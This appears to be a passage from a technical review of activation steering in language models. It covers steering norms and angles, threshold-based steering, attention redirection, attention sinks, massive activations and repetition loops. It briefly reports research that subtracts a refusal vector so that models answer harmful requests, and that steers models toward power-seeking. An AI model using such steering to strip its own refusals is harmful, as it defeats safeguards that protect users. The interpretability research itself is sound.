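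A perplexity 83 times the normal level is still far too high, though. Task scores improved by about 6 points at γ = 0.3, where perplexity rose by only 70%, and by under 5 points at γ = 0.7. So the extra length helps most at strengths that are too damaging to use, and choosing a smaller angle matters much more. The best norm may also be above 1.2, the highest value tested.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity, so it can hold the concept alongside other information. This is hard to reconcile with normalisation, because β lengthens both parts equally and the next layer receives the same input either way. But the extra length does reduce how far later updates can turn the activation, which would help if later layers respond to strong steering with unhelpful updates. The study did not test this explanation.

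Plain addition and rescaled addition also differ only in norm, but in the same study they had nearly the same perplexity at every strength. The norm seems to matter when every token is given the same concept score, but not when the same vector is added to every token. The study gives no clear reason for the difference.

Fixed-angle rotation did much worse than rescaled addition at high strength, although both preserve the activation's norm and the researchers matched their average concept scores. The first token may be part of the reason, because its activation in Llama and Qwen models has a much larger norm than the others. Adding a vector of fixed size barely changes the direction of such a large activation, while fixed-angle rotation turns it as far as any other. A later section explains why disturbing this token could degrade the model's behavior.

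An edit can degrade the model even when it preserves the concept score and the norm. In a further test, the researchers held both constant and rotated the remainder, ŵ, toward another direction. A rotation of 0.2 radians (about 11°) raised perplexity by 22% to 23% on average, and by 32% to 43% when it was toward a direction in which natural activations vary a lot. This fits the earlier finding that pushing activations in such directions does more damage than pushing them in random ones.

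These results come from one layer per model and one way of building the direction. The perplexity figures measure how well the models predict existing text, so they don't show how readable the models' own writing was.

### Leaving tokens alone when they already comply

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, use the projection to decide whether to edit a token at all. They train a classifier to separate, say, honest from dishonest responses by their activations, and take its decision boundary m as a threshold. Tokens with projections of m or more stay as they are. For the others, there are two methods:

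- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) sets the projection to a target s, as clamping does.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) adds 2α(m − ρ) to the projection. At α = 1, this reflects the token to the other side of the boundary.

In the earlier two-token example, with a boundary of 5, neither method changes the token at 8. StTP with a target of 10 moves the other token from 2 to 10, and StMP with α = 1 moves it to 8. A token at 4.9 would barely move under StMP but would jump to 10 under StTP.

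The experiments used much more aggressive settings. StMP used α = 3 or 4 in Llama 3.3 70B, and α = 4 would move the token at 2 up to 26. StTP's target was 24 or 36 standard deviations above the average for good responses. Those standard deviations are for averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens, but the targets are still far from typical. The methods limit damage mainly by editing fewer tokens rather than by keeping the edited ones close to natural activations.

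The researchers gave the model a malicious system prompt that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back toward honesty or compassion. They compared both methods with uniform addition, choosing the settings that gave the best trait score while keeping coherence reasonably high. A judge model scored the traits from 0 to 100. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with MMLU accuracy in percent:

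| Method | Honesty | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU, compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | – | 25 | – |
| Uniform addition | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

Unsteered Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU. StMP preserved this score best but also restored both traits the least, so part of its advantage may come from steering less. Under honesty steering, StTP lowered the score more than uniform addition did. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to ordinary tokens in benchmark questions, which lay below the honesty boundary in Llama, so StTP moved them all the way to its distant target. In Qwen3.6-27B, StTP lowered the score by only 0.6 points.

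The three methods can be compared more evenly on a third trait, toxicity. Uniform addition raised Llama's non-toxicity score from 19.6 to 85.0, while StTP raised it to 83.1 and StMP to 79.0. The researchers also had a judge choose between steered and unsteered answers to general instructions, where a 50% win rate means steering did not make the answers worse. Across all strengths, the win rate stayed between 44% and 51% for StTP and between 49% and 53% for StMP. For uniform addition, it was 37% at the lowest strength and 6% at the strength that gave the non-toxicity score of 85.0. The researchers measured win rates three layers later than toxicity scores, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

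The methods also differed in how much repetition they caused. In ten-turn conversations with compassion steering, uniform addition raised the share of repeated four-token sequences within a response from about 4% to 18%. The share rose less under StTP and stayed stable under StMP. With honesty steering, it stayed below 5% for all three methods, but uniform addition reused the most text from earlier turns. At high strengths, uniform compassion steering also lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to 1,000.

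Braun and colleagues met the same trade-off between damage and control when they skipped tokens that already lay far along the steering vector.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Using the same number for adding and clamping doesn't make them equally strong. In the two-token example, adding 10 gives an average projection of 15, while clamping to 10 gives an average of 10. Adding 5 would match clamping's average, with projections of 7 and 13. Any remaining difference in output would then come from how the two operations spread the concept over the tokens. Louapre compared adding and clamping at the same nominal strength, the one that had worked best for adding.

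One solution is to match concept scores, as Aparin and Gaintseva did, and another is to match the damage to the model. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) scaled the vectors they used to study steering effects until each raised the model's cross-entropy by 0.5. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team instead varied the strength of each method and plotted how often steering succeeded against the loss on ordinary text. One method is clearly better if it succeeds more often at every level of loss. Comparing methods across a range of strengths avoids picking a single strength that happens to favor one of them.

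Comparing these operations also requires using the same direction. Chalnev and colleagues added three kinds of vectors to Gemma-2-2B's activations for nine topics. They scored the output by multiplying a topic score by a coherence score, each from 0 to 1. At the best strength for each topic, SAE feature directions averaged 0.13, difference-of-means vectors 0.22, and vectors designed to raise a chosen feature with few side effects 0.36. All three used addition, so the choice of vector alone nearly tripled the score. Adding an SAE feature's direction doesn't reliably produce the text that activates the feature. For example, one feature activates on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but adding its direction made the model write the digits of years.

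Comparing clamped SAE features with added difference-of-means vectors therefore can't show whether clamping is better than adding. No experiment described here compares the two operations with the same direction, layer and tokens at several matched strengths, so the disagreement between Louapre and AxBench remains open.

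## How steering redirects attention

Steering can also damage an answer by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a problem in which a pizza delivery costs $15 and the customer adds a tip of one fifth. The unsteered model correctly answered $18. When steered toward power-seeking, it replied that the problem didn't give the cost of the pizza. The reply was fluent and the price was still in the prompt, so too little information about the price probably reached the later tokens.

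### Why only differences between keys matter

An attention head gives token j the score sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d, as described earlier. Suppose we add a steering vector r to the query with strength λ. The new score is:

(q + λr)·kⱼ/√d = sⱼ + λ(r·kⱼ)/√d

Softmax ignores any amount that all the scores share, because adding c to each one multiplies every exponential by eᶜ, which cancels in the division. Attention therefore depends only on the gaps between scores. For two tokens a and b, the gap changes by:

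λ · r·(kₐ − k_b)/√d

If r is at right angles to every difference between keys, attention stays exactly the same, however long r is.

Suppose a head has to find the price of the pizza. The token "15" has a score of 6 and 100 other tokens have a score of 0. Since e⁶ is about 403, the price gets 403/503 of the attention, or 80%. If steering lowers its score by 1 and raises the others by 1, the gap shrinks to 4 and the price gets 55/155, or 35%. Each of the other tokens gets less than 1%, but together they now supply most of the head's output. If steering had instead raised all 101 scores by 5, the attention shares would have stayed the same. With only 10 other tokens, the original steering would have lowered the price's share only from 98% to 85%.

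Steering the activation before the head computes queries and keys changes both. Let r_q and r_k be the resulting shifts in the query and the keys. The score becomes:

sⱼ + λ(r_q·kⱼ)/√d + λ(q·r_k)/√d + λ²(r_q·r_k)/√d

The last two terms are the same for every token j, so they cancel, and again only r_q·kⱼ can redirect attention. The terms cancel exactly only if every key shifts by the same amount. In residual-stream steering they cancel only approximately, because normalisation scales the steering vector differently for each token, and Llama models also rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position. If we steer only one token, the shift in its key doesn't cancel at all.

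### Which tokens lose attention

Luo and colleagues added steering vectors to the queries of every head in every layer. For each head, they defined the focus set as the smallest group of tokens that, without steering, together receive 80% of the attention. The remaining tokens form the tail. In texts averaging about 250 tokens, the focus set contained fewer than 30 tokens.

They then measured how much of a head's attention moved from the focus set to the tail as the model wrote each token. The focus set lost more attention as steering strength increased. At a strength of 4, it lost at least 10 percentage points in 31% of cases and at least 25 points in 10%.

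These figures need some caution because a set that already holds 80% of the attention has more to lose than to gain, so many kinds of disturbance would reduce its share. The set can also include the first token, which is often an attention sink. A drop in attention to that token is a different problem from overlooking a price.

The wrong answers give more direct evidence. On 100 school maths problems, power-seeking steering at a strength of 5 lowered accuracy from 75% to 53%. In 11% of its responses, the steered model wrongly stated that the problem was missing necessary information, which the unsteered model never did. These errors can explain at most half of the drop in accuracy.

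A steering vector added only to queries can affect the model only by changing the gaps between attention scores. Removing every part of the vector that changes these gaps would therefore prevent the damage but also remove the steering. When Luo and colleagues tried a partial version, removing only the directions that account for 20% of the variance in the keys, benchmark accuracy recovered but most of the steering effect disappeared.

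### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Their solution, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), removes only the parts of a vector that move attention between the focus set and the tail. It works as follows:

1. Run the unsteered model on ordinary tasks and find each head's focus set and tail. The researchers used 4,000 examples from four datasets.
2. Take many differences Δk between the key of a focus token and the key of a tail token, and average the matrices ΔkΔkᵀ. Call the result Σ. The expected squared change in the gap between a focus score and a tail score is then λ²(rᵀΣr)/d.
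3. Find the directions in which these differences are largest, which are the top eigenvectors of Σ. Keep enough of them to cover 90% of the total, and put them in the columns of a matrix U.
4. Replace r with r − UUᵀr, which removes its components along those directions.
5. Do this only in the 20% of heads where a vector of standard length would disturb the gaps most, as measured by rᵀΣr/‖r‖². The other heads keep the original vector.

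For example, if focus and tail keys differ only in their first coordinate, a steering vector of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The new vector can still move attention from one focus token to another. Luo and colleagues suspect this is how most of the steering effect survives, but they haven't tested it.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Power-seeking is a judge model's score from 1 to 4, and the other columns are percentages. The science and maths scores are averages over four steering tasks.

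| Method | Power-seeking | Truthfulness | Science questions | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| Query steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 2.49 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 14.0 |

Luo and colleagues report that SKOP keeps over 95% of the effect of query steering and cuts the loss of benchmark accuracy five- to sevenfold. Averaged over their four benchmarks, the loss shrinks about eightfold in Llama and nearly fivefold in Gemma. They chose each method's strength to maximise the steering score without regard to accuracy, which makes the rival methods look especially harmful. But SKOP also preserved far more accuracy than those methods across a range of strengths.

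Weaker steering alone doesn't explain the gain. In another test, the researchers shortened the original vectors in the selected heads to the lengths they would have after SKOP. Truthfulness was 64.5, close to the 64.1 with SKOP, but average accuracy on two benchmarks was 36.4%, compared with 62.6% with SKOP.

They also steered only the selected heads, using either the part of the vector that SKOP keeps or the part it removes:

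| Vector in the selected heads | Truthfulness | Benchmark accuracy | Cases losing at least 10 points of focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
| Removed part, scaled to the length of the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

The last row is the best evidence that moving attention to the tail causes damage. At equal length, the two parts had similar effects on truthfulness, but the one that took more attention from the focus set lowered accuracy much more.

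Long texts are a harder test because they contain more irrelevant tokens. The researchers hid a value in texts of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, asked Llama to find it, and steered the model to put its response in quotation marks. At 1,000 tokens, Llama found the value over 99% of the time with either query steering or SKOP. At 16,000, accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with query steering and 88.2% with SKOP. At that length, the model used quotation marks in 71.6% of responses with SKOP and 36.4% with query steering. The experiment covered only one model and one formatting instruction.

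### Refusal steering with frozen attention

Most steering methods described so far change the residual stream, which also feeds the values and the MLPs. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how a refusal vector acts through these routes in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They added the vector at every token in one layer to make the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracted it to make them answer harmful ones.

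Researchers estimated how much each connection between model components contributes to the change steering causes in the next token. About 10% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. Of the 100 most important connections in Gemma, 50 led to MLPs, 16 to values, and none to queries or keys. About 7% of the top connections in Llama and 6% in Qwen led to queries or keys.

They then froze attention. For each new token, they ran the model without steering, stored all its attention weights, and ran it again with steering, using the stored weights. Steering could still change what each token contributed, but not how much attention it received. In separate tests, they froze the values the same way, subtracted the steering vector from the input to the values, or subtracted it from the input to the MLPs.

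| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of effect, in percentage points | Harmful requests Llama answered | Harmless requests Llama refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 85% | 97% |
| Changes to attention weights | 8.8 | 70% | 86% |
| All changes to values | 64.0 | 25% | 1% |
| The vector's direct effect on values | 47.0 | 47% | 11% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.2 | 9% | 47% |

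The average covers all three models and both directions of steering. The losses add up to more than 100 points because the routes overlap.

The attention weights matter so little here partly because a head's output is a weighted average of the tokens' values. If every value contains the same added vector, the average contains it too, whichever tokens the head attends to. Normalisation makes the added amount vary somewhat from token to token, but the vector can still change the head's output without changing which tokens it attends to.

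Steering still affects the frozen attention weights indirectly, because they come from an unsteered run over text that the steered model has already written. Once a response begins with "I cannot", for example, ordinary attention to those words helps the model continue refusing.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) also found that steering can work without redirecting attention. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector added at the second-to-last layer improved reasoning without changing the attention pattern. A second vector, trained to be added just after the last layer's attention, worked equally well. The first vector passed through only the last layer, so these results are weak evidence about steering earlier in the network.

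### Residual-stream steering that does redirect attention

Attention plays a larger part in tasks that require the model to pick out one particular word from the prompt, which refusing a request does not. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct stories such as one in which Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before it moves to Juniper Lane. The model had to say where she would look for it.

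The researchers took the average difference between activations for stories in which the character misses the move and stories in which she sees it. They added or subtracted four times this difference at the last prompt token, just before a group of 26 heads that retrieve the answer. These heads then attended more to the other location. Restoring their original queries undid 20.8% of the shift in answer preference after subtraction and 58.0% after addition. Restoring queries in randomly chosen heads undid only 5% to 7%.

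The researchers changed only the last token, so the vector couldn't act through the values of the words in the story. That may be one reason queries mattered more here than in the refusal experiments.

Steering a single earlier token can redirect attention by changing that token's key. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B factual questions along with a text containing a false answer. Steering the false answer's token reduced the attention it received in later layers and increased attention to the subject of the question. On one set of questions, the model then gave the true answer up to 66% of the time, up from almost never. This required a steering multiplier of 30, which sharply raised perplexity. At a multiplier of 100, the model's output collapsed completely. Farahani and colleagues didn't test whether the change in attention caused the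 higher perplexity or the collapse.

### How to find out what causes the damage

The query-steering and refusal results are compatible. Luo and colleagues changed only queries, so both the steering effect and the damage had to begin with a change in attention. Cheng and colleagues changed the residual stream and measured how much of the refusal steering effect remained when they blocked each route. Their vector may control refusal mainly through values and MLPs while harming other abilities through attention. The damage may also come through values and MLPs. If so, protecting attention would do little to prevent it.

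In the refusal experiments, steering raised perplexity on a large collection of ordinary text from 12.8 to 17.6 in Gemma, from 12.0 to 15.8 in Llama and from 9.5 to 11.5 in Qwen. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure perplexity with attention frozen, so their results don't show whether changes in attention caused the increase.

Researchers have yet to steer the residual stream at increasing strengths and measure both refusal and perplexity, with and without attention patterns frozen. If steering raises perplexity by redirecting attention, freezing the patterns should bring perplexity back toward normal while preserving most of the effect on refusal. If perplexity stays high, the damage must come mainly through the value vectors and MLPs.

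Freezing could also do harm itself, because the old attention weights may not suit the steered values. The reverse swap, which puts attention weights from a steered run into an unsteered one, would help check for this. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) used both swaps on looped transformers, which pass the text through the same layers several times. In one model, steered attention alone raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, while putting unsteered attention into the steered run lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 68.1%. These figures measure the benefit of steering, but the same swaps would also measure damage.

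The first test should use existing human-written text so that both runs process the same words. When a model generates its own text, steering can still affect attention through the words the model has produced, even with the weights frozen at every step.

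## Attention sinks and massive activations

An attention sink can receive most of a model's attention. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that in the smallest GPT-2, 56% of the attention from tokens in the second half of a 40-token text went to the first token, averaged over layers 4 to 11. Steering that disturbs this sink could affect many heads at once.

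### Why heads need a sink

Many attention heads are useful only on particular inputs. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) points to a head in Gemma 7B that is active at apostrophes and one in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but not on Wikipedia text. The rest of the time, both attend to the first token. A head can't attend to nothing, but if it attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero, its output is also close to zero.

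Ran-Milo proves that models with softmax attention need an attention sink to solve a certain artificial task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a marked token, and zero everywhere else. Suppose a single-layer model attended to ordinary tokens at the unmarked positions. To output zero there, it would have to give those tokens values of zero, but then it couldn't output their average at the marked token. As the model's error approaches zero, its attention to the first token at unmarked positions must therefore approach 100%. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must have a sink at some unmarked position. With ReLU attention, where the weights don't have to sum to one, a model can solve the task without a sink. The proof covers only this task and models without MLPs, so it doesn't show that every sink in a real model is necessary.

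A small change in the sink's score can greatly increase the output of a head that finds nothing relevant in the text. Suppose the first token is the sink and has a score of 5, while 99 other tokens each have a score of 0. Since e⁵ is about 148, the first token gets 148/247 of the attention, or 60%. If its score drops by 3, it gets only 7%, and the other tokens' share rises from 40% to 93%. If the sink's value vector is zero, the head's output becomes 2.3 times as large, although the text still contains nothing relevant to the head.

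### How the first token becomes the sink

The first token can attend only to itself, while later tokens receive an average of several values, which tends to be less extreme than a single value. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested whether this difference matters by stopping one token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens. In Llama 2 7B, that token became a new sink. They also created a sink by amplifying the difference between a token's attention output and the average output. Scaling up the whole output by the same factor did not create one, so a large norm alone isn't enough.

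An early MLP then responds to the first token's unusual activation by writing huge values into a few coordinates. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and roughly defined them as values above 100 that are also at least about 1,000 times the median. In one layer of Llama 2 7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The model had massive activations in only two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

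MLPs in Llama models can produce such values because they multiply two linear functions of their input. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the output y in one of the affected coordinates of Llama 2 7B is roughly:

y ≈ λ(s·x)²

Here x is the normalised input, s is a direction that the affected coordinates share, and each coordinate has its own large constant λ. Doubling the input's component along s quadruples the output. Because the coordinates share s, their values rise together and keep nearly the same ratio. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary triggered massive activations when placed first, so a token's position matters far more than which token it is.

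*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this account. They found that an approximation behind the formula holds in only one of the six models they examined. They trace the massive activations instead to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is coordinate 894. At the first token of one example, its value was about 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. In their account, too, the output grows with the square of the input once that coordinate is large.

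The residual stream carries the massive activations through the middle layers almost unchanged, until a late layer adds nearly opposite values and cancels them. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, they last from layer 2 to layer 31. Most tokens' norms grow gradually with depth, but the first token's norm jumps early and then stays roughly constant.

Normalisation turns a first token with these large activations into nearly the same vector in every prompt. If the token has values of 2,500 and −1,500 in two coordinates and 0.5 in the other 4,094, the root mean square is about 46, so RMSNorm changes these values to about 55, −33 and 0.01. In a token with 0.5 in every coordinate, RMSNorm would change each value to 1. The coordinates that distinguish one first token from another are therefore about 90 times smaller than they would be without the large activations. Each head multiplies the normalised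 vector by a fixed matrix to get the key, so the first token's key is also nearly the same in every prompt. In heads with a sink, this key lies closer to the queries of ordinary tokens than other keys do, so it gets the highest score.

GPT-2 forms its sink differently. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, and the first MLP turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations. The heads also add a learned constant to every query, and this constant lines up with the first token's key. When Ran-Milo and colleagues gave the first token the second token's position vector, its share of attention fell from 56% to 2%. Removing the constants from the queries lowered it to 25%, while deleting the first token's embedding made no difference. Llama models have neither the position vectors nor the query constants, so an intervention that removes the sink in GPT-2 may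 do nothing in Llama.

### Models with only one of the two

Massive activations and sinks usually occur together, but a model can have one without much of the other. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports on Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, each trained from scratch with one change to the standard design. The sink ratio measures how common sinks are.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
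|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function of each coordinate alone | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Learned gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The standard pre-norm design normalises the input to each attention or MLP block but not its output. A block can therefore add very large values to the residual stream, which the next normalisation step turns into a fixed vector. Normalising the output as well limits these values, but the model still forms sinks by other means. Adding a gate that depends on the current activation allows a head's output to be reduced without a sink, and both sinks and massive activations nearly disappear.

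The last row shows the opposite case, with massive activations but few sinks. The researchers conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby text by giving them a way to ignore distant tokens. In their view, massive activations act as constants that the whole model can use.

Perplexity was about the same in all five models, so a model can learn to predict text without relying much on attention sinks or massive activations. This result does not show that they can be removed without harm from a model that has already learned to use them.

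### Removing massive activations from trained models

In the first test of this kind, Sun and colleagues (2024) set the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. In Llama 2 7B, this meant changing at most four numbers in a typical text. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, about the level of guessing. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their averages over other texts barely changed the results either, so performance seems to depend on the values but not on their variation from text to text.

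Later tests on more models gave mixed results. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, used the same two interventions. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of their models:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 2.6 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
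| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Giving all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary the same probability would give a perplexity of 32,000, so the damaged Llama did only somewhat better than uniform guessing. Mistral and Gemma 7B did far worse, because they gave the correct tokens extremely low probabilities. But zeroing hardly affected Phi-4 or Gemma 3 12B.

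Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models' performance would drop. Models in which massive activations appear and disappear abruptly tended to do worse, but Gemma 7B was an exception. In Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models, massive activations appeared only when the text began with the usual start-of-text marker. Omitting the marker also raised perplexity, so steering experiments that leave it out may start from a weakened model.

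These tests don't show whether losing the sink causes the damage. Once the massive activations are gone, normalisation no longer shrinks the first token's other coordinates, which changes its key and value vectors. Heads may then attend to the token less, or attend to it as before but receive an unfamiliar value vector.

Mao and colleagues measured the attention sink in Llama 3.2 1B while changing only coordinate 894 of the first token's input to the MLP that creates the massive activations. Normally this coordinate is about 8.8, and the first token receives an average of 89% of the attention in the next layer. The sink stayed the same when they lowered the coordinate to zero and even to −2.5. At −7.5 and below, the first token's share fell to about 46%.

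Some of that 46% would remain even without a sink, because early tokens have few others to attend to. In a ten-token sentence, perfectly even attention would give the first token 29% on average. The sink also can't depend on the coordinate alone. In one example, the first token remained a sink with its value there at zero, while the other tokens, which had no massive activations, had values between about −0.8 and 1.0. The experiment measured attention in one layer and did not measure the quality of the text.

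*A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), tested how weakening the sink affects performance in Qwen3-4B. The researchers zeroed part of the first token's input to attention, starting at the layer where massive activations form and continuing through later layers. They chose the coordinates with the largest learned constants in the normalisation step. Zeroing 10% to 70% of the coordinates made attention less concentrated on the first token, and MMLU accuracy rose slightly, from 53.8% to between 54.0% and 54.3%. Zeroing all the coordinates lowered accuracy to 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

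The choice of coordinates also mattered. Shi and colleagues saw substantial damage when they zeroed random coordinates or those with the largest values. Zeroing every coordinate harmed some abilities more than others. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed at about 20%, though they measured this on a different fine-tuned copy of the model. A model fine-tuned with the full mask in place reached 52.4% on MMLU, so it could largely adapt to having no information from the first token.

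### Long runs of one repeated token

A language model asked to repeat one word many times may eventually drift into unrelated text. In one example from *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), Llama 1 7B stopped repeating "poem" and started writing about the Industrial Revolution in the United States. The paper traces this failure to the mechanism that creates the attention sink.

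The average of identical values is the same as any one of them. In the first layer, a token that follows a long run of copies of itself therefore gets almost the same attention output as a token standing alone. If ten other tokens come before the run and attention is even, they make up half of the average after ten copies but only 1% after 1,000. Yona and colleagues prove that as the run grows, the activation of its last token approaches that of a single token with nothing before it.

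The early MLP then processes each repeated token as if it were the first in the sequence. In Llama 2 7B, neurons 7890 and 10411 write large values for both the first token and the repeated ones. Later heads give the repeated tokens the high attention that normally goes to the sink. The effect appeared after about 450 repeats in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Repeating some words, such as "dust", never produced it in Llama 2.

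Switching off these neurons greatly reduced the norms of the first token and the repeated ones. The researchers wrote a patch that keeps a sink neuron at its ordinary level for every token except the first. With the patch, Llama 1 kept repeating the word as instructed, and scores on five benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points in each of three models. This is good evidence that the extra sinks cause the drift, although the paper explains less about how they lead to the particular text that follows.

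The mechanism can't explain how repetition starts under strong steering, because it makes a model stop repeating a word and requires hundreds or thousands of copies of that word. Srivastav's steered models became repetitive within 40 tokens.

### How steering could disturb the sink

In Llama 2 7B, the first token's activation has a norm close to 3,000 once the massive activations have formed, so adding a perpendicular vector of length 50 rotates it by only about 1° and hardly changes the token's key. Rotating the activation by 30° toward a perpendicular steering direction would shrink the massive values to 87% of their size and add a component along the steering direction half as long as the original activation. This would change the first token's key and value in every later layer, which may partly explain why fixed-angle rotation did so badly in Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments.

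Plain addition is riskier at or before the layer where the sink forms. The first token still has an ordinary norm there, so adding a large vector could stop the MLP from producing massive activations. The sink forms at the second layer in Llama 2 7B and the seventh in Qwen3 8B, while many steering experiments use middle or late layers. But Cao and colleagues steered layers 0–15 of Qwen3.5-27B, which would include the layer where the sink forms if it forms as early as in other Qwen models.

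Steering can also weaken the sink without changing the first token, by changing the queries of later tokens. The first token's key is nearly the same in every prompt, so a given change to a query shifts the sink's score by a similar amount each time.

Steering the whole prompt also steers its first token, which could disturb the attention sink. This might help explain why Gemma and Llama degraded under much weaker steering when researchers steered the whole prompt than when they steered only its last token or the output. Steering every prompt token except the first would test this explanation.

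None of these papers tests whether losing the sink causes the repetition seen under ordinary steering. Researchers could test this by steering a model at increasing strengths while holding each head's attention to the first token, and that token's value vectors, at their unsteered values. If the text became repetitive at the same strength as under ordinary steering, a lost sink would not be the cause. They could also compare models. If steering degrades the output by destroying massive activations, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B should withstand early-layer steering of the first token much better than Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

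## How repetition loops start and persist

When a steered model repeats whole sentences, as in the *Typhoon* passage, each copy in the text can make the next one more likely.

### How one copy leads to the next

Language models are usually right to continue a pattern. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor", the next "Mrs" probably comes before the same name. Attention heads called induction heads do much of this copying. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains them with the sequence A B C A B. A head in an earlier layer writes information about each token's predecessor into the residual stream, so the activation at C includes information about the first B. At the second B, the induction head uses this information to attend to C and raises the probability that C comes next. These two kinds of heads are enough for copying in a small two-layer model, but larger models copy in more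 complicated ways.

The same ability can trap a model in a loop:

1. Steering, or something else, concentrates the next-token probabilities on a few tokens, and the model starts a phrase it has already written.
2. The program appends these tokens to the text.
3. Induction heads attend to the earlier copy and raise the probability of the token that came next there.
4. If the model completes the phrase, the heads have two earlier copies to match next time, so the probabilities narrow further.

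Suppose the token that continues a phrase has a 20% probability, and each extra copy of the phrase adds 2 to the token's logit. Its probability rises to 65% after one extra copy, 93% after two and 99% after three.

The length of a loop depends strongly on the model's chance of leaving it at each token. If that chance is constant, the average length in tokens is one divided by the chance, so 0.2 gives 5 tokens and 0.002 gives 500. For a ten-token sentence, the probability of repeating it once more without a change is 11% in the first case and 98% in the second. If the program always picks the most likely token, random sampling can't end the loop.

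*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts this kind of explanation with one based on repetitive training text, though the two are compatible. It describes earlier results in which models trained on more repetitive text repeated themselves more, and in which the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determined whether induction heads formed.

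### Repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for MLP neurons involved in repetition loops in four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each model and compared each neuron's average output over the 30 tokens before the loop with its average over the first 30 tokens of repetition. A small number of neurons became much more active, and in Gemma 2B the activity of the strongest ones kept rising as the loop went on. Most were in the last layer, with a second group in the middle layers.

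Setting these neurons to zero at the start of the loop reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Adding 1.0 to their outputs in other texts caused loops. In one example, the model finished its current sentence and then copied sentences from before the intervention, which suggests that the neurons promote copying in general rather than particular words.

Adding 1.0 to the activations of randomly chosen neurons also made many texts loop, though fewer than adding it to the copying neurons did. Hiraoka and Inui suspect that unstable activations contribute to repetition too. If so, a steering vector could start a loop without acting directly on the copying neurons.

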